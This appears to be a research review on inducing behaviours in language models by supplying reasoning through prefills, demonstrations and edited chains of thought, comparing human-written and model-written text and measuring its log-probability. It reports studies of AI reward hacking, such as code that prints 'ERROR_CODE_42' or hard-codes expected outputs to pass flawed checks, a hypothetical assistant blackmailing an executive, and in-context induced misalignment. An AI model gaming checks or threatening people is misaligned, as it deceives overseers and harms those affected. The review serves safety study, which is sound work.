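# Human-written and model-generated reasoning text as controls when a prompt is used to induce a behaviour in a language model

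## Why researchers supply a model with reasoning, and why the source matters

Behaviour induction means getting a language model to show a chosen behaviour by changing its input, without training it. A plain request is sometimes enough, but researchers often also give the model reasoning, a few sentences that work towards a decision, and check whether it behaves as the reasoning suggests. A person, another model or the tested model itself can write those sentences. The source affects what researchers can conclude, because a model can respond to a text's phrasing as well as its content.

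### How a model continues text

A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) write this as P(wᵢ | w₍<ᵢ₎), the probability of the token at position i given all the tokens before it. To generate text, the software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. In their example, the text so far is "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and, after "all" is added, gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The probability of the continuation "all the" is the product, about 0.34. Researchers usually take the natural logarithm of this product, here about −1.1, and call it the log-probability. A value closer to zero means the model assigns the text a higher probability.

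The model processes its own earlier output as context, just as it does the prompt, and tokens carry no label showing whether the model generated them or a person wrote them. Chat systems mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, but a researcher who controls the raw text can write in either turn, and so can insert reasoning into the model's. The wording may still reveal the insertion, because the model assigns a low probability to a sentence it would almost never have produced.

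A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer or action. Reasoning models write one by default, while some other models write one only on request. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) told models to break the problem into steps and reason for at most 100 words, and ended the prompt with the opening of a numbered list for the model to complete. The answer is a continuation of the chain, so a change to the chain can change the answer. Testing whether it does in a given case takes more than one run, because the same prompt yields a different chain each time. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats any one chain as a draw from a distribution of possible chains.

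### Where the reasoning can go

Researchers can put reasoning in the instructions, either in the system prompt (the standing text that sets the model's role and task) or in the user's message. This presents it to the model as somebody else's argument. A user might write that the deadline is tonight and that nobody will check the figures, and the model can disagree without contradicting anything it has said. Instructions can also work indirectly, by describing a character whose reasoning the model should produce. In a separate version of their experiment, the goal-selection researchers told each model that it was an undergraduate taking part in a psychology study for course credit.

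A demonstration is a worked example in the prompt. In the experiments relevant here, it consists of a question, reasoning steps and an answer, followed by a new question for the model to treat in the same way. This changes the model's context but not its weights. Research in this area already treats authorship as a variable. *Thoughts-as-Planning* (2026), for example, lists hand-crafted and automatically generated reasoning chains separately among the methods it uses for comparison.

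A prefill is text that the researcher places in the model's own turn, which the model then continues as if the text were its own. Anthropic recommended the technique to developers in *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, for skipping preambles, enforcing an output format or keeping a role-play character consistent. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, distinguish three places for a prefill. The researcher can plant reasoning in the model's thinking and cut it off mid-sentence, so that the model has to go on reasoning before it answers; write the first 25 words or so of the visible answer; or fabricate a complete earlier turn and follow it with a new question from the user. In all three places, the text appears where the model's own words normally would, so an unfamiliar phrase is more conspicuous than it would be in a user's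 message.

Access to these places has narrowed. Anthropic at first allowed prefills only when extended thinking, its setting for longer reasoning, was off. According to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, launched in June 2026, return an error when a request contains an assistant prefill, and the service never returns their raw chain of thought. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the company encrypts the reasoning its models return and that, on recent models, the service now checks that the system prompt, tools and messages before a block of reasoning are the ones that produced it. The check applies to new accounts on some models and to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anyone who wants to edit a native chain of thought therefore needs a model with open weights or a provider that still permits it. Wang and colleagues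 worked around the limit on closed models by opening a thinking tag inside the visible answer, but they concede that this is not equivalent to hidden reasoning.

### Why researchers supply it

If a behaviour S has probability p(S), a researcher must sample 1/p(S) responses on average to see it once, or 100,000 responses for a behaviour with a probability of one in 100,000. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) point out in *PosteriorBench* that such rare behaviours still matter, because users call a released model far more often, and with more varied inputs, than testers do. Adding a few sentences of reasoning to the model's response can make the behaviour likely enough to study. EleutherAI, a research group, uses these prefills to study reward hacking, in which a model games the check on its work instead of doing the task. The researchers start the model's chain of thought with the opening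 of reasoning that favours an exploit, let the model complete the rest, and count how often an exploit follows.

Reaching the behaviour is only part of what such a study needs. Xun and colleagues define the target as the behaviour posterior,

p_S(y) = p(y) · 1[y ∈ S] / p(S),

where y is a transcript, p(y) is the probability that the model produces it, and the bracket equals 1 if the transcript shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. In words, this is the model's ordinary distribution over transcripts, restricted to those in which the behaviour occurs. Planted reasoning can produce plenty of transcripts inside S that the model would hardly ever reach unaided. They prove that the model can behave this way in that context. They are poor evidence of how the behaviour comes about when nobody has planted anything.

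Researchers also supply reasoning to find out whether it causes a model's action. A model may write reasoning that leads to a decision the prompt had already settled. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tests for this by taking the prompt from one decision and adding the beginning of the reasoning from another, in which the model had acted differently. It then measures whether the model favours the action that went with the prompt or the one that went with the transplanted reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning at about 10%, 50% and 90% of its length, and compare 396 mismatched pairs with 396 controls in which the prompt and reasoning agree. Macar and colleagues ask a similar question about single sentences. When a model that resorts to blackmail has written a sentence about its own survival, they ask whether that sentence contributed to the blackmail.

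Safety evaluators also use planted text to test whether a model continues misconduct from its earlier turns. Wang and colleagues call these tests misalignment-continuation evaluations.

### When nothing changes

Suppose a model working as an office assistant finds a compromising email and threatens an executive in 40 out of 100 runs. A researcher wants to know whether caution would reduce the threats. She inserts a sentence she wrote herself into the middle of the chain of thought, "I should be careful here, because this could hurt someone", and runs the model another 100 times, but it still makes a threat in 40 of them.

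She might conclude that cautious thoughts have no influence on this decision, but the model may instead have ignored the sentence because it was out of place. If the model had been writing clipped notes about timing and leverage, it may have passed over a polite full sentence and resumed its plan. In that case, the same thought in the model's own style might have stopped some of the threats. She would see the count of 40 under either explanation, and running the test 1,000 more times would give a more precise estimate without showing which explanation is right.

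A change in the count would also be ambiguous, because phrasing can imitate an effect of content as well as hide one. If the threats fell to 20, the caution might have caused the drop, or any out-of-place sentence might have interrupted the plan.

Macar and colleagues trace the difficulty to an assumption in earlier work. Researchers inserted or replaced sentences by hand and assumed that, if the chain of thought matters causally, these edits should change behaviour in predictable ways. But the model may correct or ignore an edit. OpenAI researchers are more sceptical of planted text in general. They wanted to measure how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what a grader rewards, and they argue that experiments in the context window cannot measure this reliably, because models can be suspicious of claims placed there. They instead train the beliefs into the model with synthetic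 documents. Their objection concerns factual claims about a grader, which a model may have reason to doubt, and does not necessarily apply to a sentence of reasoning in the model's own turn. It is still a reason to test for suspicion before trusting a null result. Training also has a drawback, because the trained model is no longer quite the one the researcher set out to study.

### Who can write it

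Macar and colleagues call text on-policy if the tested model could plausibly have produced it at that point, given what came before, and off-policy otherwise. Because this depends on the preceding text, the same sentence can be on-policy in one reasoning chain and off-policy in another. Off-distribution phrasing is a narrower term for wording or format to which the model assigns low probability in that context, whatever the content.

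The possible sources of reasoning text differ in how much the researcher decides and how much is left to a model:

- A person writes the text by hand for the experiment.
- Another model writes it, usually to order. For *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), the researchers gave GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, a survey question together with the answer, and had it write 60 to 120 words of first-person reasoning leading there. They used the result for training, but the recipe would serve equally well for a prompt.
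- The tested model writes it under an instruction, such as a persona or a request to argue for one option. The researcher then removes the instruction and keeps the text.
- The tested model writes it in another context, for instance in reply to a different question, and the researcher transplants it.
- The tested model writes it in the same context. The researcher lets it write again many times from the chosen point (resampling) and keeps the versions that express the intended meaning. Macar and colleagues pick these out automatically, by how close each candidate comes to the target in meaning.

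Some sources fall between these entries. EleutherAI trains a copy of the tested model only on exploits, without reasoning, and then uses the reasoning that the copy writes. The copy is technically a different model, but the researchers expect it to still reason much like the original because the training didn't directly target its reasoning.

Writing the reasoning by hand gives a researcher exact control over its content. She can write two sentences that differ in a single claim and put the same pair into every reasoning chain and every model under study. She can also write thoughts that the tested model never expresses, which is the only way to study some behaviours. Resampling cannot supply those thoughts because it only selects from what the model produces. Even if the model does express a given thought once in 100,000 attempts, finding one example by resampling takes about 100,000 samples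 on average, and the rare behaviour was hard to study for the same reason.

The advantage of using the model's own text is that it has the sentence length, hesitations and formatting that the model normally produces. Text from the same context also fits what precedes it. However, the researcher has less control over the wording, since two resampled sentences that both express doubt will differ in other ways that she did not choose. As a compromise, the researcher can choose the conclusion and have another model word it, but this text needs checking as well. In the study of value preferences, the researchers compared the length of the chains and the number of hedging expressions between their groups, because they were concerned that systematic differences in wording could have effects of their own.

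### Authorship and probability

Text can be familiar or unfamiliar to a model whether a person or a model wrote it. Models learn from very large collections of text, much of it by people, so many ordinary human sentences are also likely model outputs. If a person types "Let me check the dates again" into a chain of thought about a schedule, she may have typed exactly what the model was about to write. In that case, the sentence is on-policy by the definition above, even though a person wrote it.

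Reasoning written by another model may also be improbable under the tested model, because models write differently. Even the tested model's own sentences become off-policy when a researcher moves them to a place where they do not follow. EleutherAI therefore measures how natural each piece of reasoning is, defined as its log-probability under the tested model, even though all the reasoning in its experiments comes from models.

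A piece of reasoning has a source, a content and a probability, and an experiment that compares "human" with "model" reasoning may vary all three. The source is who or what wrote the text, and the content is its meaning. The probability is how likely the tested model is to produce that text in a given context, so it depends on both the model and the context. A researcher can often change the probability without changing the content by rewording the text, for example from "Such a threat would be unethical" to "Hmm, wait, threatening him would be wrong".

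Rewording cannot always turn off-policy text into on-policy text, because some content is improbable for a given model in any words. A model with thorough safety training may have no natural way to write that it enjoys defrauding people. If it rejects such a passage, the content alone could explain the rejection. Wang and colleagues built their main test from harmless preferences, such as indie versus blockbuster games, so that they would not mistake ordinary refusals for recognition of planted text.

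## Reasoning inside worked demonstrations: does it matter who wrote it?

Researchers first compared human-written and model-generated reasoning in worked demonstrations. Most of this work dates from 2022 and 2023, when models seldom reasoned step by step unless prompted to. The researchers wanted to raise scores on maths and exam questions, and they measured accuracy. Someone who wants to induce a behaviour also needs to know whether the model adopted the reasoning it was shown, and a rise in accuracy is weak evidence of that.

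### Human authors compared with one another

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) named the method in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They wrote out the reasoning for eight maths problems by hand and used these as demonstrations. Google's PaLM 540B solved 56.9% of GSM8K, a collection of maths word problems, with these demonstrations, compared with 17.9% when the demonstrations gave only questions and answers.

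To vary the author, three team members, Annotators A, B and C, then independently wrote reasoning for the same example questions. Their only instruction was to write down the steps that led to the answer, so each wrote in a personal style. The table shows the percentage of questions that LaMDA 137B, another Google model, answered correctly.

| Task | No reasoning | Annotator A | Annotator B | Annotator C |
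|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems (GSM8K) | 6.5 | 14.3 | 15.5 | 17.6 |
| Maths problems (MAWPS) | 43.2 | 57.9 | 58.2 | 60.1 |
| Plausibility of sports sentences | 59.5 | 85.8 | 75.4 | 81.1 |
| Joining the last letters of words | 5.8 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 68.1 |
| Tracking a coin | 49.0 | 99.6 | 77.5 | 71.4 |

Examples with reasoning outperformed examples without it, whichever annotator wrote the reasoning. On the maths problems, the annotators' examples produced scores within about three points of each other. On the coin task, where the model has to work out whether a coin is still heads up after some people flip it and others don't, the scores were up to 28 points apart. The order of the examples may account for part of that gap. Over five random orders, the standard deviation was 11.1 points for Annotator C's examples and 0.3 for Annotator A's.

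Annotator A also wrote a more concise version, which lowered the GSM8K score to 11.1% but slightly raised the scores on three other maths collections. The team then drew three random sets of eight examples from the GSM8K training data, where crowd workers had written the reasoning. These gave 12.6%, 12.7% and 12.6%. Wei and colleagues concluded that the method does not depend on a particular linguistic style. Their data support this conclusion about whether reasoning helps at all, but less so about how much it helps. They also report that two co-authors could not write examples that got a model to reverse a list of five items, while a third wrote examples with which the model solved the task perfectly.

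Examples written by different people can produce results 28 points apart, even when the writers are given the same questions and the same instruction. A comparison of human and model text that uses only one human author therefore cannot separate the effect of a human source from the effect of that particular author.

### Replacing the human author with the model

Wei and colleagues suggested that a language model could write the reasoning. Later that year Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*, built a procedure for this called Auto-CoT. It groups the questions in a dataset by meaning, usually into eight clusters, and picks a question near the centre of each. The tested model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, answers that question after the prompt "Let's think step by step". The procedure keeps the question and its answer if the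 question has at most 60 tokens and the reasoning has at most five steps. Otherwise it tries the next question in the cluster. Nobody checks whether the answer is right. GPT-3 then receives its own worked answers as demonstrations for new questions.

On ten datasets, model-written demonstrations did as well as human-written ones or slightly better. They averaged 71.7% against 70.6%, and the largest gain was 3.5 points, on a set of addition and subtraction problems. With Codex, an OpenAI model for code, the model-written demonstrations scored 3.4 and 7.3 points higher on two datasets and 3.6 points lower on a third.

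The example questions changed along with the reasoning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of who wrote the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues also took the human scores from the earlier paper. The human authors had reused one set of examples for most of the arithmetic datasets, whereas Auto-CoT made a new set for each dataset from that dataset's questions. Any of these differences could produce a one-point gap. The experiment does show that the gain from demonstrations did not require a human author.

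Their preliminary tests showed a drawback of using the tested model's own text. They gave GPT-3 the examples most similar to each test question, with its own reasoning attached, and it solved 82.8% of MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems. With randomly chosen examples, it solved 86.2%. GPT-3 tended to make the same mistake on similar questions and to repeat that mistake when it appeared in the examples. One test question asked how long a chef would need to cook the rest of his potatoes. In the examples, GPT-3 had calculated the time for all the potatoes, and it did the same for the test question.

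GPT-3 was retested on 128 questions it had got wrong without examples. When the examples contained model-generated reasoning, it failed again on 46.9% with examples similar to the question and on 25.8% with random ones. On two datasets with human-annotated reasoning, similar examples did better than random ones, by 0.4 points on one and 3.5 on the other. Zhang and colleagues attributed the difference to the correctness of the reasoning, which is a property of its content, but a researcher who saw only the scores could easily have attributed it to style.

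### Expert reasoning and GPT-4's own

Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, compared the two sources more directly. They tested GPT-4 on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the United States medical licensing exam, with five fixed examples in the prompt. GPT-4 scored 83.8% when clinical experts had written the reasoning in the examples and 86.9% when GPT-4 had written it, a difference of about 39 correct answers on the full set.

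The two sets of reasoning differed in more than who wrote them. The experts had written theirs for a different model, Google's Med-PaLM 2. GPT-4's reasoning was longer and used smaller steps. On a question about rib pain, the expert almost immediately picks the one muscle with the right attachment. GPT-4 first names the muscle mainly responsible for the movement, notes that it is not among the options, and then argues for the best available one. The researchers also discarded any reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, which limited GPT-4's examples to questions it could already solve.

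Nori and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap: GPT-4's reasoning may suit the model's own strengths and limitations, or the experts may have built in assumptions that do not hold for every question. They test neither. The greater length and detail of GPT-4's reasoning could also explain the gap. They could have narrowed down the explanations by having GPT-4 reword the experts' reasoning without adding or removing a step. The gap is about as large as the one between two human annotators, A and C, on GSM8K, although that was a different model and task.

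### Wrong reasoning and odd wording

If a model learns from the content of demonstrated reasoning, wrong reasoning should make it perform worse. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, using the same version of GPT-3 that Auto-CoT used. They rewrote the reasoning in every example by hand so that it no longer led logically to the answer. One example asks how many chocolates are left if Leah has 32, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The sound version adds 32 and 42 and subtracts 35. The altered version starts from the sister having 10 more than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, and subtracts an unexplained 6 to reach 39, the correct answer.

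On 800 GSM8K problems, the model scored 15.4% with no reasoning in the examples, 48.5% with sound reasoning and 39.5% with the altered, invalid reasoning. Wang, Min and colleagues say that invalid demonstrations retain over 80–90% of the performance. The fairer measure is the share of the improvement over no reasoning, and here the invalid reasoning kept 73% of it.

When the model solved a new problem correctly, its steps were almost always valid, even though those in the examples were not. The relevance of the example reasoning mattered far more than its validity. When the researchers replaced both the numbers and the wording of the reasoning with material unrelated to the example question, accuracy fell to 11.0%, below the score with no reasoning. When they kept the material but scrambled its order, accuracy was 23.1%.

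In *Text and Patterns*, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) ran similar tests on PaLM-62B and added one on phrasing. They rewrote the reasoning in the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, so that "Shawn started with 5 toys" became "With 5 toys, Shawn started". Such sentences are uncommon on the web, and the researchers wanted to know whether the frequency of a text affects performance. This was an early test of off-distribution phrasing with the content held constant. In separate prompts, they kept the normal word order and made the equations or facts wrong. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

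| Task | No reasoning | Original reasoning | Wrong equations or facts | Yoda's word order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems (GSM8K) | 10.1 | 27.4 | 24.4 | 23.2 |
| Plausibility of sports sentences | 71.1 | 93.7 | 46.0 | 68.3 |
| Working out dates | 31.6 | 45.2 | 44.8 | 30.8 |
| Sorting numbers | 46.0 | 60.6 | 64.8 | not tested |

The odd word order removed about a quarter of the model's gain from reasoning on the maths problems, and all of it on the sports and date tasks. The model also copied that order in its own reasoning, with sentences such as "A baseball player Bryce Harper is", and may have done worse because it had to reason in an awkward form. The lower scores therefore do not show that it discounted or misunderstood the examples. Rewording a demonstration can affect the score through both the text the model reads and the text it goes on to write.

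The sports task is also an exception to the finding that wrong reasoning does little harm. The model judges whether a sentence like "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line" is plausible, and the correct examples check that the player and the action belong to the same sport. With false facts in the examples, accuracy fell to 46.0%, slightly worse than guessing. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh suggest that the model may have been actively producing wrong answers. The model can do arithmetic correctly whatever the examples contain, but its answer in the sports task depends directly on the pattern of the reasoning. Many induced behaviours have no correct answer, so the maths results may understate how much faulty or unusual reasoning would affect them.

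### Models that already reason

Reasoning models do not need demonstrations to start reasoning, and demonstrations that include reasoning can hurt their performance. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes two ways this happens. The model may miss a useful idea in the example or fail to apply it to the new problem. It may also treat the example and the new question as equivalent because they share so much vocabulary, and then copy intermediate steps and sometimes the conclusion.

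The paper illustrates the copying with a demonstration about minimising the difference between two four-digit numbers made from the digits 1 to 8. Its reasoning splits the digits into two groups that each sum to about 18. The new question also mentions the digits 1 to 8 but is about divisibility by 22. The model copied the two groups and declared that the digits in odd and even positions each sum to 18, without working through the conditions for divisibility. If the number uses each digit once, divisibility by 11 does require two sums of 18, so the case is better evidence of unjustified copying than of a false result. GPT-3 made a similar mistake with the potatoes when the examples were wrong, but this example was sound for its own question, so checking demonstrations for correctness would not have prevented the problem.

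### Examples that induce misconduct

Safety researchers have since used demonstrations to induce bad behaviour. In emergent misalignment, a model that has seen one narrow kind of bad conduct, such as reckless financial advice, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers first observed this after fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, credit Afonin and colleagues with finding that examples in the prompt can have the same effect without training. Afonin and colleagues attributed this effect to a conflict between safety and following the context.

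Liu and colleagues asked which feature of the context was responsible. They took harmful answers about finance and extreme sports from other researchers' released datasets and put eight at a time into the prompt. The same answers appeared word for word in two conditions, either as demonstrations, each following a user's question, or as excerpts from documents to consult. The model then answered 64 questions, most on other subjects, and a second model scored the responses.

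Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time with the documents. With the demonstrations, the rate was 30.0 percentage points higher for finance and 31.6 points higher for sports. The gap remained when the researchers removed every question that touched on money, physical risk, medicine, illegality or acutely vulnerable people. In one case, a user felt isolated after moving abroad. After the demonstrations, Gemini recommended cutting off the user's social support to force a "sink-or-swim" adaptation, but after the documents it suggested learning the language gradually and building a community.

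Further tests showed that the context had to contain harmful content and present it as behaviour to continue, but did not have to use a question-and-answer format. The same question-and-answer pairs had no effect when the prompt labelled them as negative examples or as cases involving third parties. When the answers were in documents instead, an instruction to continue in the same style raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 68.0%. The same instruction with harmless text of matching length produced no misaligned answers.

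The effect depends on the model. xAI's Grok 4.1 had a smaller gap, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 had none. Grok's answers also depended on where the text appeared. When told to continue the pattern, it gave misaligned answers to 35.2% of questions if the financial advice was in its own earlier turns, but to fewer than 2% if the same advice came from a tool. Gemini followed the pattern in both cases. Failing to induce a behaviour in one model is therefore weak evidence that the same prompt would fail in another.

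The harmful answers were identical in both conditions, so their author cannot explain the gap. For the same reason, the experiment cannot show whether answers from a different author would have worked better or worse. The examples also contain no reasoning, and bad advice alone was enough to change Gemini's behaviour on unrelated subjects.

### Whether the model adopted the reasoning

A demonstration shows the model a format, a topic and a kind of speaker as well as an argument, and any of these can change the model's behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that a plain description of a persona could substitute for the harmful examples. When Wei and colleagues moved the reasoning in their examples to after the answer, LaMDA scored 6.1% on GSM8K, about the same as with no reasoning. The prompt still contained worked solutions, but they no longer led the model to reason before it answered.

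A researcher might write three demonstrations to test whether time pressure makes a coding model cheat. In each, the reasoning includes a note that the deadline is close, and the solution hard-codes the outputs the tests expect. If the model then hard-codes outputs in 30 of 100 runs on new tasks, compared with 2 of 100 without the demonstrations, the argument about the deadline may have caused the increase. But the model may also have copied the form of the solutions or continued in the role of an assistant that cuts corners.

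She can delete the reasoning and keep the solutions. If the count stays near 30, the argument added little. If it falls, she still has to try a different argument for the same shortcut, perhaps that the tests are trivial. Any reasoning in favour of cheating might strengthen the impression of a careless assistant. She should also read what the model writes on the new tasks. If it mentions a deadline when the task has none, it has copied the wording of the examples. If it hard-codes only when a deadline is close, she has better evidence that it applied the argument.

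Another difficulty is that changing the author may change the reasoning in other ways. Suppose GPT-4 rewrites her demonstrations and the count rises to 45. The new reasoning may be longer or more explicit about the shortcut, just as GPT-4's medical reasoning was longer and more detailed than the experts'. To attribute the extra 15 runs to the source, she would need versions from several people and several models, all with the same solutions and steps. Even then, the model writes fresh reasoning for each new task, whereas it would continue from the supplied argument if the text were placed in its own turn.

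## Measuring how improbable the supplied reasoning is for the model

A researcher who puts reasoning in the model's own turn can measure how likely the model was to write it there. This likelihood shows whether the text is unusual for the model, but finding out why takes further tests, and the likelihood alone does not predict how the text will affect behaviour.

### Scoring a text

The researcher gives the model the prompt followed by the supplied reasoning and records the log-probability of each reasoning token, given everything before it. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes adding these values to get the log-probability of the whole text, or dividing that sum by the number of tokens to get an average. Raising e to the power of the sum gives the probability of the whole text.

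In *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) show how Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, scores the sentence "But again, only some cases are covered." Its eight tokens have log-probabilities of −6.69, −4.38, −2.46, −0.96, −1.29, −0.81, −0.11 and −0.53. The total is −17.23, or a probability of about one in 30 million, and the average is −2.15 per token.

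An extra token can never raise the sum, so sums are hard to compare between texts of different lengths. Averages adjust for length but tend to be higher for long steps. In the same example, a 67-token step that also starts with "But again" averages −0.41, although its sum is about −27 and it is less probable as a whole than the short sentence. Wang, Miao and colleagues explain that the first token of a step usually has a low probability, because the reasoning could go in many directions there, and that this one low value affects the average less in a long step. One of their remedies is to leave out the first token of every step, which raises the short sentence's average to −1.51. Without such a correction, a person who writes in shorter steps than the model will get a lower average even if the wording is just as familiar to the model.

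The average can also hide an unfamiliar style in a long text, because the early sentences become context that can make the style of later ones more predictable. *The Signal is in the Steps* (Just, 2025) found that whole-text averages were poor at selecting training examples when the candidates came from several models, and instead scored each step with only a little preceding context. In a prefill experiment, the tested model sees the whole text, so the main score should use the full context. Reporting the first sentence's score separately would show how abrupt the insertion is.

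A score also needs a baseline. A summed log-probability of −30 may be ordinary where many continuations are plausible, but very unusual where the next sentence is almost fixed. The researcher can sample 200 continuations from the model at the same point, cut them to the length of the supplied text, and score them all. If the supplied text scores lower than 199 of the 200, it is off-distribution at that point. The scores have to come from the tested model, which usually means a model with open weights. The option in OpenAI's recipe, for example, returns log-probabilities only for tokens the model generates, not for text the user supplies.

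### Odd wording or rare content

A low log-probability can mean that the wording is unusual or that the model rarely produces the idea in any wording. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes part of this problem in multiple-choice tests. "Computer" and "PC" can express the same answer, but the model divides its probability between them, so each word gets a lower probability than the answer as a whole. A full sentence has far more possible wordings. If a doubt can be worded in 10,000 ways, each with a probability of one in a million, it appears in 1% of the model's responses, even though each wording has a log-probability of about −13.8.

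Paraphrasing a sentence helps to show whether its wording or its content caused a low score. Suppose "Such a threat would be unethical" scores −45 at a point where the model's own sentences score between −15 and −30. If "Hmm, wait, threatening him would be wrong" scores −24 there, the wording caused most of the low score. If 20 paraphrases all score below −40, the content is probably rare for the model, though they may have missed a wording that the model often uses. Resampling, as Macar and colleagues use it, is a more direct check because it shows how often the model expresses the thought in any words.

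The tested model can write the paraphrases. The prompt from *RePO* (2026), a training method, would suit this purpose. It gives a model a worked solution and asks it to restate the reasoning in its own words, without omitting or simplifying anything and without mentioning the reference. The researcher then has to remove the instruction and the original text before scoring the paraphrase, because the model would assign a high probability to almost any close paraphrase if the original were still in the context.

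Rewriting by another model may change the score only slightly. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) used GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, to measure the perplexity of people's personal narratives before and after three other models rewrote them. Perplexity is e raised to the power of minus the average log-probability, so lower values mean more predictable text. GPT-5.4 lowered it by 22.6%, Claude Sonnet by 9.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 4.5%. The rewrites were more typical for GPT-2, but this does not establish that they would be typical for a current reasoning model.

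### Three sources of prefill

EleutherAI measured both the probability of planted reasoning and its effect on behaviour, aiming to detect reward hacking during training while it was still rare. The researchers used their own dataset, djinn, which has about 1,200 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each problem has two checking programs, one deliberately flawed and one secure, and a solution counts as an exploit if it passes the flawed check and fails the secure one. In one type of problem, the flawed program counts the text "ERROR_CODE_42" as a passed test. In another, it skips all tests if the code contains a certain comment. The problem statement includes a hint about the flaw, and the researchers kept only problems that DeepSeek Chat V3 could not solve honestly.

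The tested model was GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. EleutherAI had first tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, on Alibaba's Qwen 3 models. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that those models learned to exploit very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. The researchers later fine-tuned models on one set of exploits and tested them on others without asking them to cheat. GPT-OSS-20b exploited the new flaws in about 25% of cases and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5%. The main study therefore fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b on exploits and saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training.

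EleutherAI then compared three sources of reasoning:

- A second copy of GPT-OSS-20b, which the researchers call the donor. They fine-tuned it on the exploits used in the test, with a coding question followed directly by an exploitative solution. When they let it reason again, it still exploited in about 34% of cases, and its reasoning usually stated the intention.
- A fine-tuned Qwen 3 8b. Its reasoning generally mentioned the exploit only halfway through or later, so another language model identified where that part began and the prefill started there.
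- Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, without fine-tuning. The researchers prompted it with the question and a successful exploit, and asked for plausible reasoning that led to it.

EleutherAI left reasoning out of the donor's training examples to keep the donor's style close to the tested model's. If the examples had included reasoning, the donor would have learned to imitate whoever wrote them.

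The table shows the results at the first checkpoint, when the tested model had barely begun its training.

| Source of prefill | Log-probability, 5 words | Exploits, 5 words | Log-probability, 100 words | Exploits, 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the tested model | −15.8 | 4.1% | −145.9 | 18.6% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen 3 8b | −44.5 | 3.8% | −264.9 | 3.8% |
| Prompted Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −28.8 | 0.5% | −327.9 | 0.9% |

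The copy's reasoning was the most probable at both lengths and led to the most exploits. But probability alone does not predict how often a text leads to exploits. At five words, Claude's text was far more probable than Qwen's but led to exploits about one-eighth as often. Qwen's text was almost as effective as the copy's, although it was much less probable. At 100 words, Claude's text was the least probable of the three, so the ranking by probability also depends on length.

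The sources also differed in content. The copy's prefills came from runs in which it had exploited the problem, while Claude was explaining an exploit that it had been shown. Qwen's prefills began in the middle of its reasoning, which may partly explain their low probability at five words. The rates are also imprecise because the researchers generated only one to three completions per problem at each checkpoint and length. A rate of 0.5% corresponds to fewer than ten exploits. With Qwen's text, the rate was 3.8% at five words, 1.0% at ten, 7.6% at 45 and 3.8% at 100, which looks more like noise than an effect of length.

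EleutherAI's study is evidence that reasoning from a close relative of the tested model can work better than reasoning from two unrelated models. It did not test human-written prefills, so it provides no direct evidence about them. A person who had read many of GPT-OSS-20b's reasoning chains might write openings more probable than Claude's.

Studies of training data have also produced mixed results on whether more probable text is better. In *From Weeks to Hours* (2026), several models rephrased the same problems, and the model to be trained scored how probable each rephrasing was. The models whose rephrasings were most probable were the best teachers. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) found that highly probable reasoning often taught a model little and very improbable reasoning also worked badly, while reasoning of moderate probability worked better.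 The first comparison varied only the wording of the problems, while the second used reasoning that also differed in content. Both concern training, so they are only indirect evidence about prompts.

### Induced and spontaneous rates

At the first checkpoint, GPT-OSS-20b exploited 4.1% of problems when its reasoning began with five words supplied from the donor, and 0.029% with no words supplied. To estimate the spontaneous rate from the induced rate, a researcher needs to know how often the model writes such an opening by itself.

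Let y be an opening of a fixed length, p(y) the probability that the tested model writes it, and r(y) the probability of an exploit after it. The spontaneous rate is the sum over all possible openings:

p(exploit) = Σ p(y) · r(y).

A prefill experiment measures r(y), the rate at which opening y leads to an exploit, only for the openings the researcher chose. An opening with a log-probability of −15.8 occurs about once in 7 million responses. If 4.1% of those responses lead to an exploit, this opening accounts for about one exploit per 180 million responses. The model's total exploit rate also includes exploits that follow other openings, some of which may be far more common.

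Since no one can try every opening, EleutherAI used importance sampling, a method that draws samples from one distribution and reweights them to estimate a quantity under another. Let q(y) be the probability that the donor writes the opening. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(y) leaves the sum unchanged:

p(exploit) = Σ q(y) · [p(y) / q(y)] · r(y).

This is now an average over openings from the donor, in which each exploit counts in proportion to the weight p(y)/q(y). The researchers draw m openings, let the tested model complete each one, and calculate

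estimate = (1/m) · Σ Eᵢ · p(yᵢ) / q(yᵢ),

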